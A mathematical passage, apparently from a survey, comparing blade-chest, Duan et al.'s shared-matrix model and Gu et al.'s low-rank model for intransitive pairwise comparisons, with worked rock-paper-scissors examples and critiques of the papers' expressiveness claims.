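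*Modeling Intransitivity in Pairwise Comparisons with Application to Baseball Data* shows how the distance form handles rock, paper, scissors by placing each item's blade at the chest of the item it beats. If the three chests are the corners of an equilateral triangle, the winner's blade is at distance zero from the loser's chest, while the loser's blade is one side length from the winner's chest. The log-odds of the favourite winning equal the square of the side length, so a side length of 1.48 gives every favourite a 90% chance of winning.

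### Rock, paper, scissors on a circle

In the inner-product form, one blade number and one chest number per item are enough. We can treat the two numbers as coordinates and describe each item by its distance r from the centre and its angle θ, so that its blade is r cos θ and its chest is r sin θ. If all items are the same distance from the centre and equally strong, the formula becomes

M(i,j) = r²(cos θᵢ sin θⱼ − cos θⱼ sin θᵢ) = r² sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

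Each item beats those less than 180° anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than 180° clockwise from it. Three items spaced 120° apart therefore form a cycle. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so a 90% win rate requires 0.866r² = log 9, which gives r² ≈ 2.54 and r ≈ 1.59.

| | Angle | Blade | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0° | 1.59 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 120° | −0.80 | 1.38 |
| **Paper** | 240° | −0.80 | −1.38 |

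For rock against scissors, the log-odds are 1.59 × 1.38 − (−0.80) × 0, or about 2.2. The other two contests give the same figure.

Rotating the whole circle changes every item's blade and chest values but no probability, so the individual values don't measure attack or defence. For example, a quarter turn makes each item's old blade its new chest, and its old chest, with the sign reversed, its new blade. If rock has a large blade and no chest, an analyst therefore can't conclude that it is strong in attack or weak in defence.

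This freedom also makes the model's parameters harder to count. *Modeling Intransitivity in Pairwise Comparisons with Application to Baseball Data* gives 2d(n − 1) as the number that data could determine. That is too high for small tables. With three items and d = 1, the formula gives four parameters, but there are only three pairwise probabilities.

### Items within a half-circle

If the items all lie within less than half a turn of the circle, they form no cycles. The one furthest clockwise beats all the others, the next beats all but the first, and so on. If they do not fit within a half-circle, and no two are exactly opposite each other, then three of them surround the centre and form a cycle. Moving an item towards or away from the centre makes its contests closer or more lopsided but never changes which item is favoured.

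When the items lie close together, the sine of an angle is nearly proportional to the angle, so the model behaves almost exactly like Bradley–Terry with the angles as scores. Wider spacing can produce odd probabilities even without a cycle. If A, B and C are at 0°, 80° and 160° on the circle above, A beats B and B beats C 92% of the time each, but A beats C only 70% of the time. These probabilities satisfy weak but not moderate stochastic transitivity.

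### When strength breaks a cycle

Suppose rock has a strength g and the other two have strengths of zero. Rock's log-odds against scissors rise to 2.2 + g, and paper's log-odds against rock fall to 2.2 − g:

| Rock's extra strength | Rock beats scissors | Scissors beats paper | Paper beats rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 96% | 90% | 77% |
| 2.2 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 31% |

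The cycle disappears when rock's lead in strength reaches 2.2. That lead alone would make rock a 90% favourite over paper, so it cancels paper's advantage in the matchup.

Whether the cycle survives depends only on how much stronger each item is than the one that counters it. Suppose paper is 1.5 weaker than rock, and scissors is 1.5 weaker than paper. Rock is then 3 stronger than scissors, but this doesn't break the cycle because rock already beats scissors. Paper still beats rock about two thirds of the time, and scissors beats paper equally often.

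The fitted γ captures only part of an item's strength, because the interaction term can also make one item better than another overall. In the example with items at 0°, 80° and 160°, γ is zero for all three, but A beats both of its opponents and C loses to both. Okahara and colleagues separate the two effects using a theorem that any matchup matrix can be split in exactly one way into a table of score differences and a cyclic remainder in which every row sums to zero. When the matchup matrix is complete, each item's score is the average of its row, including the zero on the diagonal.

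The split gives A, B and C scores of 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A is favored over B, B over C, and C over A, each with log-odds of 1.38. But A's score is 2.24 higher than C's, so A is favored over C overall.

Okahara and colleagues object that models such as blade-chest represent cycles only implicitly, which makes them hard to interpret and gives no explicit measure of how cyclic the data are. This is a fair criticism of the vectors but less so of the fitted matrix M, because an analyst can split any such matrix into transitive and cyclic parts. The split does not show how uncertain each part is.

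### How many dimensions a table needs

Chen and Joachims proved that with enough dimensions the blade-chest model can reproduce any matchup matrix M. For n items, n dimensions are enough. To show this, let item i's chest vector have a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, and let its blade vector be half of row i of M. Then a_blade·b_chest is entry b of a's blade, which is ½M(a,b). Likewise, b_blade·a_chest is ½M(b,a), which equals −½M(a,b) because M is skew-symmetric. Subtracting the second from the first gives M(a,b), so the model doesn't need strengths. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, rock's blade is (0, −1.1, 1.1) and its chest is (1, 0, 0).

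A standard result in linear algebra lowers the requirement to n/2 dimensions, rounded down. One dimension is therefore enough for any three items, but some larger games need more. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, the five-item version of the game, each item beats two others and loses to two. Spacing the five items evenly around our circle gives the right favourite in all ten contests, but each item beats the next one round 92% of the time and the one after that only 82%. Making all ten contests equally lopsided takes a second dimension.

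The construction in the theorem's proof uses 20,000 blade and chest numbers to store the 4,950 log-odds of a hundred items, so the theorem does not show that the model can describe real comparisons with few numbers. For a hundred items, the model, including its strengths, has fewer numbers than a table of the log-odds only if d is 24 or less.

The theorem also does not show that the model can predict anything. If nobody has compared items 1 and 2, the same construction with n dimensions can reproduce any value of M(1,2) without changing the rest of the table. Predicting unseen pairs therefore requires a restriction, such as a small d or a penalty on large vectors.

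Adding a fourth item to rock, paper, scissors shows how a small d produces predictions. With d still at 1 and the strengths left out, the blades of rock, paper and scissors sum to zero, and so do their chests, so the new item's log-odds against the three must also sum to zero. If it beats rock and scissors 73% of the time each, its log-odds are 1 against each, and the model predicts log-odds of −2 against paper, a 12% chance of winning.

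That prediction could easily be wrong, since the newcomer may be better than all three. Adding a strength term for the newcomer allows for this, but then two results no longer determine the third. In general, we need about 2d + 1 results to place a newcomer among items whose vectors we already know, and only results beyond those test the model.

There is no agreed way to choose d in advance. Makhijani and Ugander note that little is known about the right number of dimensions, and they read Chen and Joachims's experiments as showing only modest gains over Bradley–Terry at low d. *Modeling Intransitivity in Pairwise Comparisons with Application to Baseball Data* argues against fixing d at all. A small d may be too rigid when every pair has its own peculiarities, yet may still use more numbers than a simple pattern needs. The paper instead proposes sorting the pairs into groups and letting the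 data determine the number of groups. Each group has its own fixed bonus for the favourite, added to the difference in strength, and rock, paper, scissors needs only one such bonus.

Makhijani and Ugander also use several dimensions but combine them differently. In their majority vote model, each item has an odd number of scores. Two items compete in a separate Bradley–Terry contest on each score, and the item that wins more contests wins overall. This is a noisy version of choosing flats by counting attributes. With the points from the earlier example as scores, flat A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 58% of the time. Tripling all the points raises the figure to 91%. Makhijani and Ugander prove that three scores per item can produce cycles of any length and strength, and can match any set of probabilities for three items. However, no model that allows cycles can have a concave log-likelihood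 under the conditions they consider, so their model is no easier to fit than blade-chest.

### Vectors computed from features

The basic blade-chest model learns each item's vectors from that item's own comparisons, so it can't predict anything about an item that has none. It also assumes that a contest has the same odds in all circumstances. Chen and Joachims addressed both problems later in 2016 by computing the vectors from descriptions of the items and of the setting, such as the weather at a tennis match or whether someone choosing a restaurant is using a mobile phone.

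Write x_a for the features of item a and z for the features of the setting. One neural network, f, turns them into a blade, and another, h, turns them into a chest. The interaction term becomes

M(a,b | z) = f(x_a,z)·h(x_b,z) − f(x_b,z)·h(x_a,z)

This is skew-symmetric for any f and h, so the networks do not have to learn that the two players' chances add up to one. The approach suits any contest in which the two sides have the same role and differ only in their features. If one side has a built-in advantage, such as playing at home, its features must include that advantage.

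A change of setting can reverse which player is favored, even if it affects only one of them. Suppose that in still air player A has a blade of 1 and a chest of 0.5, while player B has a blade of 1 and a chest of 1.5. A's log-odds of winning are 1 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, which is a 73% chance. If wind weakens A's serve and cuts A's blade to 0.2, the log-odds fall to 0.2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.2, which is a 45% chance.

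A scalar reward model's scores also depend on a setting, the prompt, but they cannot represent a cycle of preferences among responses to the same prompt, whereas blade and chest vectors computed from the same prompt and responses can.

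## The model of Duan et al.: one vector for each item and two shared matrices

The blade-chest model fixes in advance how two items' numbers combine, multiplying each item's blade by the other's chest. In *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2017) instead learn from the data which numbers interact. Each item has a single vector, and all items share two matrices that turn any two vectors into log-odds.

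### The formula

Write a and b for the vectors of two items, each a list of d numbers. The log-odds that the first item beats the second are

M(a,b) = aᵀΣb + aᵀΓa − bᵀΓb

where Σ and Γ each have d rows and d columns. To compute aᵀΣb, multiply every entry of a by every entry of b, weight each product by the matching entry of Σ, and add the results.

This first part, the interaction term, equals s(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) when d = 2, where s is the top-right entry of Σ. This is s times the blade-chest formula with one blade number and one chest number. For larger d, Σ has a separate weight for each pair of coordinates. Four coordinates form six pairs, whereas a blade-chest model with two blade numbers and two chest numbers uses only two of them.

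The rest of the formula is the strength term. Since aᵀΓa depends only on a, it is a single number for each item, like γ in the Bradley–Terry model. In blade-chest, γ can take any value, but here an item's strength depends on Γ and the same vector that determines its matchups. Two items with the same vector must therefore be equally strong.

Duan and colleagues call both Σ and Γ "transitive matrices". The name is confusing because Σ allows cycles. Without Σ, the formula is a difference of two scores. They also describe the model as learning a distance metric, but unlike a distance, aᵀΣb can be negative, and it is zero for any two vectors that point in the same direction, however far apart they are.

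### Why Σ must be skew-symmetric

Swapping the two items must reverse the sign of M. The strength term already does this. The interaction term becomes bᵀΣa, which equals aᵀΣᵀb, so it changes sign for every choice of vectors only if Σᵀ = −Σ. If Σ were instead the identity matrix, the interaction term would be a·b in either order. Two equally strong items with a·b = 1 would then each have a 73% chance of beating the other.

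This constraint causes trouble during fitting. The gradient of M with respect to Σ is abᵀ, the table of all products of an entry of a with an entry of b. It is generally not skew-symmetric, so a step along it would break the constraint. Duan and colleagues avoid the problem by writing

Σ = Σ′ − Σ′ᵀ

and fitting Σ′, which can be any d × d matrix. The difference is always skew-symmetric, and setting Σ′ = ½Σ produces any skew-symmetric Σ, so the change excludes nothing. The gradient with respect to Σ′ is abᵀ − baᵀ.

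The entries of Σ′ are partly redundant, since adding a symmetric matrix to Σ′ leaves Σ unchanged. An analyst could instead fit only the d(d − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of Σ and copy them below it with the opposite sign.

### The fitting procedure

Duan and colleagues fit the vectors and both matrices together:

1. Merge all results between the same two items into one record of win counts.
2. Start from random values and draw one record at random.
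3. Compute the gradient of that record's log-likelihood and move a, b, Σ′ and Γ a small step in the direction that increases it.
4. Include three penalties in the objective: half the sum of the squared lengths of all the vectors, the size of Σ′ and the size of Γ. The size of a matrix here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
5. Repeat until the estimates settle, then compare different values of d and of the penalty weights by cross-validation, which scores each setting on results kept out of the training data.

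The procedure samples a pair with a hundred comparisons no more often than a pair with one, but it takes a larger step when the counts are larger. The objective printed in the paper subtracts the penalties from the likelihood, which is probably a mistake, because the text describes maximising the log-likelihood.

The penalties on the two matrices use the norm rather than its square, so they can drive all of a matrix's entries to zero together. An unsquared penalty stays equally strong as the matrix shrinks, whereas a squared one weakens and so rarely removes the matrix altogether. The unsquared penalty can therefore remove the strength term if that term adds little to the fit.

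For cross-validation, Duan and colleagues split the individual results at random into three parts before merging results for the same pair. A pair with many results will usually appear in all three parts. Their choice of d therefore mostly reflects how well the model predicts further contests between opponents that have already met, which is easier than predicting contests between opponents that haven't. They also score each setting by how often it picks the winner, so estimating a 60% chance more accurately doesn't improve the score if the model already picks the right favourite.

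In a later paper, *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison*, Gu, Duan and Kashima call this model Blade-Chest-Sigma. In their comparison, they try 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100 dimensions for the earlier models, with penalty weights and learning rates from 0.00001 to 100 in powers of ten.

### One matchup and one gradient step

Let d = 2, with a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1). Let Σ have 1 in the top right, −1 in the bottom left and zeros on the diagonal, and let Γ have 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The interaction term is 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, which favours a. The strengths are 0.5 for a and 1 for b. The log-odds that a beats b are 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is a 62% chance.

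Now suppose the record drawn shows that a won one of four comparisons with b. The model expected 4 × 0.622 = 2.49 wins, so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to M is 1 − 2.49 = −1.49. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalties, each parameter changes by −0.149 times the gradient of M:

| Parameter | Gradient of M | Its value here | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Σb + 2Γa | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.70, 0.15) |
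| b | −Σa − 2Γb | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.15, 1) |
| Σ′, top right | a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Γ, top left | a₁² − b₁² | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Γ, off the diagonal | a₁a₂ − b₁b₂ | −1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Γ, bottom right | a₂² − b₂² | −1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The top-right entry of Σ is twice that of Σ′, so it falls from 1 to 0.70. The interaction term drops to 0.37, and b's lead in strength grows from 0.5 to 1.36. The chance that a wins falls to 27%, close to the observed 25%.

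The step also changes the odds between items that were not in the comparison, because it changes both shared matrices. For example, an item with vector (0, 1) had an 18% chance of beating an item with vector (1, −1) before the step and has a 29% chance after it, although neither vector changed. In the basic blade-chest model, the same step would have changed only the numbers belonging to a and b.

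### Recovering blade-chest

Duan and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that their model contains the inner-product form of blade-chest. Take d′ blade numbers and d′ chest numbers for each item and stack them into one vector of length 2d′. Then fix Σ at the block matrix

J = [ 0  I ; −I  0 ]

where I is the d′ × d′ identity matrix and the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. Multiplying out gives

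aᵀJb = a_blade·b_chest − a_chest·b_blade

which is the blade-chest interaction term. To remove the strength term, the theorem lets the norm of Γ shrink to zero and assumes that all the vectors have the same length. The difference in strength is then at most twice the squared length times the norm of Γ, so it shrinks to zero as well.

Setting Γ to zero makes the assumption about lengths unnecessary. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, take equal lengths to mean that all items have equal skill. That is true if Γ is a multiple of the identity matrix, but not in general. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length, but a Γ with 1 in the top left and 0 elsewhere gives them strengths of 1 and 0.

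Duan and colleagues leave the strengths γ out of their formula for blade-chest, so their theorem recovers that model without them. They conclude that their own model is more expressive. But containing another model only shows that theirs can represent at least as much. Showing that it is more expressive also requires a matchup table that it can represent and blade-chest cannot.

### Whether the model can represent more

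A standard theorem in linear algebra, which *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) uses to break games into simpler parts, shows how little a learned Σ adds. Any skew-symmetric matrix with d rows is a sum of at most d/2 terms, rounded down, each of the form uvᵀ − vuᵀ for some pair of vectors u and v. Putting this sum into the interaction term gives

aᵀΣb = Σₗ [ (uₗ·a)(vₗ·b) − (vₗ·a)(uₗ·b) ]

where the Σₗ on the right means a sum over the terms. If we call uₗ·a the item's l-th blade number and vₗ·a its l-th chest number, this is the blade-chest formula. In matrix notation, stack the u vectors above the v vectors as the rows of a matrix P. Then Σ = PᵀJP, and the blade-chest numbers of item a are the entries of Pa. Learning Σ therefore amounts to a change of coordinates. With d = 2 and s = 4, for example, doubling every vector and resetting s to 1 leaves the interaction term as it was.

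Other papers use the same fact. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) applies it to whole tables of game results and calls each term a disc game, because each term places the players as points on a plane. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which proposes a preference model for language models, proves that one fixed matrix is enough for any skew-symmetric table with an even number of rows. Its proof moves the size of each block into the vectors by multiplying them by the square root of that size.

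None of these papers extends the argument to the strengths in Duan and colleagues' model, but the remaining steps are short. The number aᵀΓa depends on only one item, so blade-chest can use it as that item's γ. Blade-chest with d/2 dimensions, rounded down, can therefore produce every matchup table that Duan and colleagues' model produces with d dimensions.

We can also convert a blade-chest model with k dimensions and any strengths into the model of Duan et al. We first subtract the lowest strength from all the strengths, which makes them nonnegative without changing any probability. We then stack each item's blade and chest as in Theorem 1 and add a coordinate containing the square root of the item's shifted strength. Γ has a 1 on the diagonal for this coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and Σ has zeros in this coordinate's row and column. Then aᵀΓa is the shifted strength, and the two models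 give the same table of probabilities.

| Any table from | also comes from |
|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues' model, d dimensions | Blade-chest with strengths, d/2 dimensions (rounded down) |
| Blade-chest with strengths, k dimensions | Duan and colleagues' model, 2k + 1 dimensions |
| Blade-chest without strengths, k dimensions | Duan and colleagues' model, 2k dimensions |

The first two rows imply that the two families are identical when d is odd. For example, Duan and colleagues' model with three dimensions gives exactly the same tables as blade-chest with one blade number, one chest number and a free strength. Lee and Chen (2026) point out in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* that the rank of a skew-symmetric matrix must be even, so an odd d always leaves at least one direction in which Σ has no effect. Γ can represent strength in that direction. Spearing and colleagues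 say the model requires an even d, but Duan and colleagues require only that d be above 1.

When d is even, blade-chest with strengths and d/2 dimensions can represent everything this model can, and sometimes more. One example adds a champion rock to softened rock, paper, scissors. The champion plays like ordinary rock, but its log-odds are 1 higher against every opponent, so it beats scissors 96% of the time, ordinary rock 73% and paper 23%. Blade-chest needs only one dimension for this, because the champion can have the same blade and chest as ordinary rock and a γ that is 1 higher.

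Duan and colleagues' model cannot reproduce these results with d = 2. Let r be the vector of ordinary rock and r′ that of the champion. The two vectors must differ, or the two rocks would be equally strong. The champion's advantage is then the same against rock, paper and scissors only if (r′ − r)ᵀΣx is the same for all three of their vectors x, so the three vectors must lie on a straight line. For points on a line, the interaction term is proportional to the difference between their positions, which makes those positions ordinary scores. Rock, paper and scissors could then form no cycle. A third dimension solves the problem by representing the champion's extra strength separately.

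The claim of greater expressiveness does hold against blade-chest without strengths, if both models have the same number of entries per item. With two entries per item, blade-chest has one blade number and one chest number, and no fourth item can beat all three of rock, paper and scissors. Duan and colleagues' model with d = 2 allows such an item if Γ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the fourth item's vector is longer than the other three.

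Even this advantage disappears if blade-chest gets one more dimension. Spearing and colleagues note that the blade and chest vectors can also represent the strengths. If each item's extra blade number is its strength γ and its extra chest number is 1, the new dimension contributes exactly γₐ − γ_b.

Duan and colleagues report small gains in accuracy over blade-chest. When both models have enough dimensions, these gains therefore cannot come from tables that blade-chest is unable to represent, but they could come from differences in fitting, penalties or the chosen dimension. Gu and colleagues found that the two models performed almost identically on synthetic data generated from blade and chest vectors without strengths. Either model could match the true table, so the result tests the fitting more than the expressiveness of the models.

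### What a shared matrix may still help with

Two models that can represent the same tables may still learn different tables from the same data, because the penalties affect them differently. Suppose a hundred items have vectors of length 1, with d = 2, s = 1, Γ = 0 and all penalty weights equal to 1. The vector penalty, which is half the sum of the squared lengths, is 50, and the norm of Σ′ is about 0.7. Halving every vector and multiplying Σ′ by four leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the vector penalty falls to 12.5 while the norm of Σ′ rises only to 2.8. The total penalty therefore drops from 50.7 to 15.3.

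Blade-chest has no shared matrix to carry the scale of the log-odds, so the same penalty weight on its vectors shrinks the log-odds more. A fair comparison has to tune the penalty weight separately for each model. Which form of penalty works better on real comparison data is an open question, and there is no algebraic reason to expect the shared matrix to work better.

Computing strength from the vector could make it easier to predict results for new items. Once the matrices and the other vectors are known, a new item adds d unknown numbers, compared with d + 1 in a blade-chest model with strengths and d/2 dimensions. With d = 2, two results can be enough to predict the third, although the equations are quadratic and may have more than one solution. The accuracy of the prediction depends on whether strength is related to style. It would fail for the champion rock, which has the same style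 as ordinary rock but a different strength.

A shared matrix has a clearer use when the vectors are known in advance. Duan and colleagues learn every vector, so a change in Σ can always be undone by a change in the vectors. But suppose the entries are measured attributes, such as the points for size, location and price in the example of the three flats. The vectors are then (3, 2, 1) for flat A, (2, 1, 3) for B and (1, 3, 2) for C. Set Γ to zero and let Σ be

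| | Size | Location | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Location** | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| **Price** | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A are each 1, so each flat beats the next 73% of the time. Each entry of Σ now measures how a strength on one attribute fares against a strength on another. Because the vectors are fixed, M is linear in Σ and Γ, so ordinary logistic regression can fit them without the difficulty of learning vectors and matrices at once. Three flats are too few to test such a model, since three weights can match any three log-odds. With many items and few attributes, the same weights would have to fit far more results.

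### Why the vectors have no unique reading

When the vectors are learned, the data cannot determine them uniquely. If we replace every vector a by Qa, where Q is any invertible d × d matrix, and replace Σ by (Q⁻¹)ᵀΣQ⁻¹ and Γ by (Q⁻¹)ᵀΓQ⁻¹, every Q cancels and all the probabilities stay the same. Q can rotate the vectors, as in blade-chest, but it can also stretch them unequally, which can change their lengths and the angles between them.

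If rock, paper and scissors lie on a circle, for example, we can double the first coordinate of all three vectors and halve Σ, and every favourite still wins 90% of the time. But the circle becomes an ellipse, and rock now looks like an outlier because its vector doubles in length, from 1.59 to 3.18, while those of paper and scissors grow only to about 2.1. An analyst who plots the learned vectors and treats nearby points as similar items may therefore see similarities that come only from the choice of coordinates.

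The same freedom reduces the number of parameters the data can determine. Spearing and colleagues count d(3d/2 + n − 1) identifiable parameters for n items, or 1,140 for a hundred items with d = 10, which is too high. The vectors have nd entries. A skew-symmetric Σ has d(d − 1)/2 free entries, and Γ has d(d + 1)/2 relevant ones because only its symmetric part affects the strengths. Together, the matrices add d² entries to the count, but the freedom to choose Q, which also has d² entries, removes the same number. The data can therefore determine at most nd numbers, or 1,000 in this case.

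The penalties remove some of the ambiguity by favouring short vectors and small matrices. The ambiguity due to rotations remains, because rotations leave every vector length and Frobenius norm unchanged.

Even the division into interaction and strength is partly arbitrary. If each item has the vector (γ, 1), Σ is J and Γ is removed, the interaction term is γₐ × 1 − 1 × γ_b, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the vectors stay the same but Σ is removed and Γ has ½ in both off-diagonal positions and zeros on the diagonal, each item's strength is γ and every probability is unchanged. With equal penalty weights, the total penalty is also the same, because Σ′ in the first version and Γ in the second have the same norm, about 0.7.

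A large interaction term in this model is therefore not evidence of cycles. An analyst has to compute the log-odds for every pair and look for cycles in the resulting table, which does not depend on the coordinates used in the fit.

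## The model of Gu et al.: a low-rank matrix of matchups

Blade-chest and the model of Duan et al. both learn vectors for each item and compute the matchup matrix from them. Gu et al. instead describe all the matchups with one matrix and keep it simple by limiting its rank. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows we can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

### From vectors to a matrix

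The interaction term in blade-chest depends only on the products of one item's blade with another's chest. Gu and colleagues collect these products in an n × n matrix Y, where Y(i,j) is the product of i's blade and j's chest, and write

M(i,j) = γᵢ − γⱼ + Y(i,j) − Y(j,i), with rank(Y) ≤ D

Written as a matrix, the interaction term is Y − Yᵀ, which has the same form as Σ′ − Σ′ᵀ in the model of Duan et al.

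For a given D, this model allows exactly the same tables as blade-chest, although the paper presents it as a generalisation. Any matrix of rank D or less is the product of an n × D matrix and a D × n matrix, so we can split Y into D blade numbers and D chest numbers for each item.

If D = 0, every entry of Y is zero and only the strengths remain, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. If D has no limit, the model can produce any matchup matrix by setting Y = ½M, as blade-chest can with enough dimensions.

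As with Σ′, adding a symmetric matrix to Y leaves M unchanged but can change Y's rank. For softened rock, paper, scissors, Y = ½M has rank 2, but a Y of rank 1 gives the same probabilities. D therefore limits only the lowest rank among the Ys that fit a table.

### One dimension is enough for a cycle

With D = 1 and no strengths, each item has one blade number b and one chest number c:

M(i,j) = bᵢcⱼ − cᵢbⱼ

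As the circle for rock, paper, scissors showed, this allows a cycle. Gu and colleagues show the same thing using only the signs of the chests. Suppose i beats j and j beats k. If the chests of i and k are positive and j's chest is negative, then k must beat i. To see why, we can rewrite the formula as

M(i,j) = cᵢcⱼ(bᵢ/cᵢ − bⱼ/cⱼ)

If all the chests are positive, the item with the larger ratio b/c is always the favourite, so the ratios work as scores and there is no cycle. A negative chest reverses an item's results against every item with a positive chest. For example:

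| Item | Blade | Chest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| j | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| k | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The log-odds are 1 for i against j (a 73% chance of winning), 1 for j against k (73%) and 2 for k against i (88%). If j's chest were 1 instead of −1 and the ratios stayed the same, the ranking would be k, j, i.

The matrix Y in this example has rank 1, because its rows are all multiples of (1, −1, 1). But M has rank 2:

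| | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i** | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| **j** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **k** | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Row i of Y − Yᵀ is bᵢ times the list of all chests minus cᵢ times the list of all blades. Every row is a combination of the same two lists, so the rank is 2 unless the lists are proportional. In that case, Y is symmetric and the interaction term is zero. Increasing D by 1 adds at most 2 to the rank of M.

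A Bradley–Terry table also has rank 2 unless all the scores are equal, because each row is a linear combination of the list of scores and a list of ones. The rank of M alone therefore does not determine whether the table contains cycles.

### What a rank limit rules out

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of any three items must sum to zero round the loop. With D = 1 and no strengths, the equivalent rule involves four items:

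M(a,b)M(c,d) − M(a,c)M(b,d) + M(a,d)M(b,c) = 0

Five of the six log-odds therefore usually determine the sixth. Suppose A's log-odds against B, C and D are 1, 2 and 1, and B's against C and D are 1 and 2. Then M(C,D) − 4 + 1 = 0, so the model predicts that C beats D with log-odds of 3, or 95% of the time.

The rule also explains why no fourth item can beat all three items in a cycle such as rock, paper and scissors, or lose to all three. In either case, the three terms of the equation would have the same sign and could not sum to zero. Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that if no item beats or loses to all the members of a three-item cycle, some choice of blades and chests with D = 1 gives the right favourite in every pair. *Extremal number of arborescences* (2024) includes a numerical test for the forbidden pattern. In a four-item table with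 1 for each win and −1 for each loss, the determinant is 9 when the pattern is present and 1 otherwise.

Finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest favourites is generally hard for large tables, but this restriction makes it easy. Rajkumar and colleagues show that, for tables that D = 1 allows, we can run an ordinary sorting algorithm with each item in turn as the starting point and keep the best ranking.

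Larger values of D allow more patterns, but not all. Rajkumar and colleagues describe a pattern of 12 items that D = 2 cannot produce without strengths, and they suspect the same is true of a pattern of eight. Some patterns of n items require M to have a rank of at least about √n, so a hundred items can require a D of about 5 or more.

Many patterns need a much smaller D. Rajkumar and colleagues start from a ranking and add a rank-2 correction for each item that beats one ranked above it. If the strengths supply the ranking, D never has to exceed the number of such items. For example, suppose one weak team in a league of a hundred beats ten of the strongest, and the higher-ranked team is the favourite in every other matchup. One dimension is enough to get every favourite right, although matching the exact probabilities may take more.

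Rajkumar and colleagues also examined 114 real tables of favourites, including votes and sushi preferences, each with 5 to 23 items. Of these, 76 satisfied the condition for D = 1. A table that follows a ranking also satisfies the condition, so some of the 76 may contain no cycles.

An analyst with incomplete and noisy results cannot check these conditions directly. Duan, who presents the same model in the 2021 thesis *Predicting with Structured Data*, acknowledges that the right dimension is hard to identify.

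### The network

Gu and colleagues do not estimate the entries of Y directly. They compute them with a neural network:

1. Each player has an identity code, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in that player's position.
2. An embedding layer converts the code into the player's vector x, whose entries the network learns.
3. The network takes xᵢ and xⱼ in that order and computes Y(i,j).
4. The same network takes the two vectors in the opposite order and computes Y(j,i).
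5. The difference Y(i,j) − Y(j,i) is M(i,j), and the logistic function turns it into a probability.

Training adjusts the vectors and the network's weights to make the observed winners as likely as possible. Swapping the players swaps the two outputs, so M is skew-symmetric for any weights, and a player always has a 50% chance of beating an identical opponent. Like the basic blade-chest model, the network cannot usefully predict results for someone who has played no matches.

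Gu and colleagues argue that their network is simpler than the neural version of blade-chest because it has no separate blade and chest vectors to update. This saves little training time in practice. Duan reports that the network took 28.6 seconds to train on a set of sushi preferences, compared with 29.1 for neural blade-chest, 8.7 for ordinary blade-chest and 0.5 for Bradley–Terry.

### The linear version cannot produce a cycle

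The paper begins with a linear version of the network:

Y(i,j) = A(xᵢ; xⱼ) + b

The semicolon means that the two vectors form one long column. Let A₁ be the half of A that multiplies xᵢ and A₂ the half that multiplies xⱼ. If the output is a single number, then

Y(i,j) = A₁xᵢ + A₂xⱼ + b

Y(j,i) = A₁xⱼ + A₂xᵢ + b

and subtracting gives

M(i,j) = (A₁ − A₂)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which player i's score is (A₁ − A₂)xᵢ, so it cannot produce a cycle, however long the vectors are. This follows directly from the formula, but Gu and colleagues do not mention it. In the linear version, the rank of Y is never more than 2, because each entry is the sum of one number for i and one for j. Gu and colleagues say that the rank matches the dimension of the network.

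They also say that the linear version includes blade-chest as a special case, in which A consists of two blocks, B and C. Block B could extract the first player's blade and block C the second player's chest. But blade-chest then multiplies the two, and the linear formula has no multiplication. With that step added, the formula becomes

Y(i,j) = (Bxᵢ)·(Cxⱼ)

This version can produce cycles. It also respects the rank limit, because the rank of Y cannot exceed the number of rows in B.

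Gu and colleagues also propose a more general version with a non-linear layer, which can produce cycles without multiplying the two players' vectors. For example, suppose the vector for each of the three flats from earlier contains its points for size, location and price, and the network has one hidden unit for each attribute. Each unit takes the first flat's points minus the second's, adds 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. Y is the sum of the three units' outputs.

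For flat A against flat B, the differences are 1, 1 and −2, so the units output 2, 2 and 0, and Y(A,B) = 4. In the opposite order, they output 0, 0 and 3, so Y(B,A) = 3. The log-odds that A beats B are therefore 4 − 3 = 1, which is a 73% chance. The calculations for B against C and C against A differ only in the order of the attributes, so B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

This small network is a case of Tversky's attribute-by-attribute model, with φ(1) = 2 and φ(2) = 3.

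A single hidden unit cannot produce a cycle if its output never falls as its input rises, which is true of most common activation functions. The unit's input is the sum of a number pᵢ for the first player and a number qⱼ for the second. If the unit counts positively towards Y, i can be the favourite over j only if pᵢ + qⱼ > pⱼ + qᵢ, which is equivalent to pᵢ − qᵢ > pⱼ − qⱼ. The differences p − q therefore rank the players. A cycle needs at least two units that rank them differently.

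### The network and the rank limit

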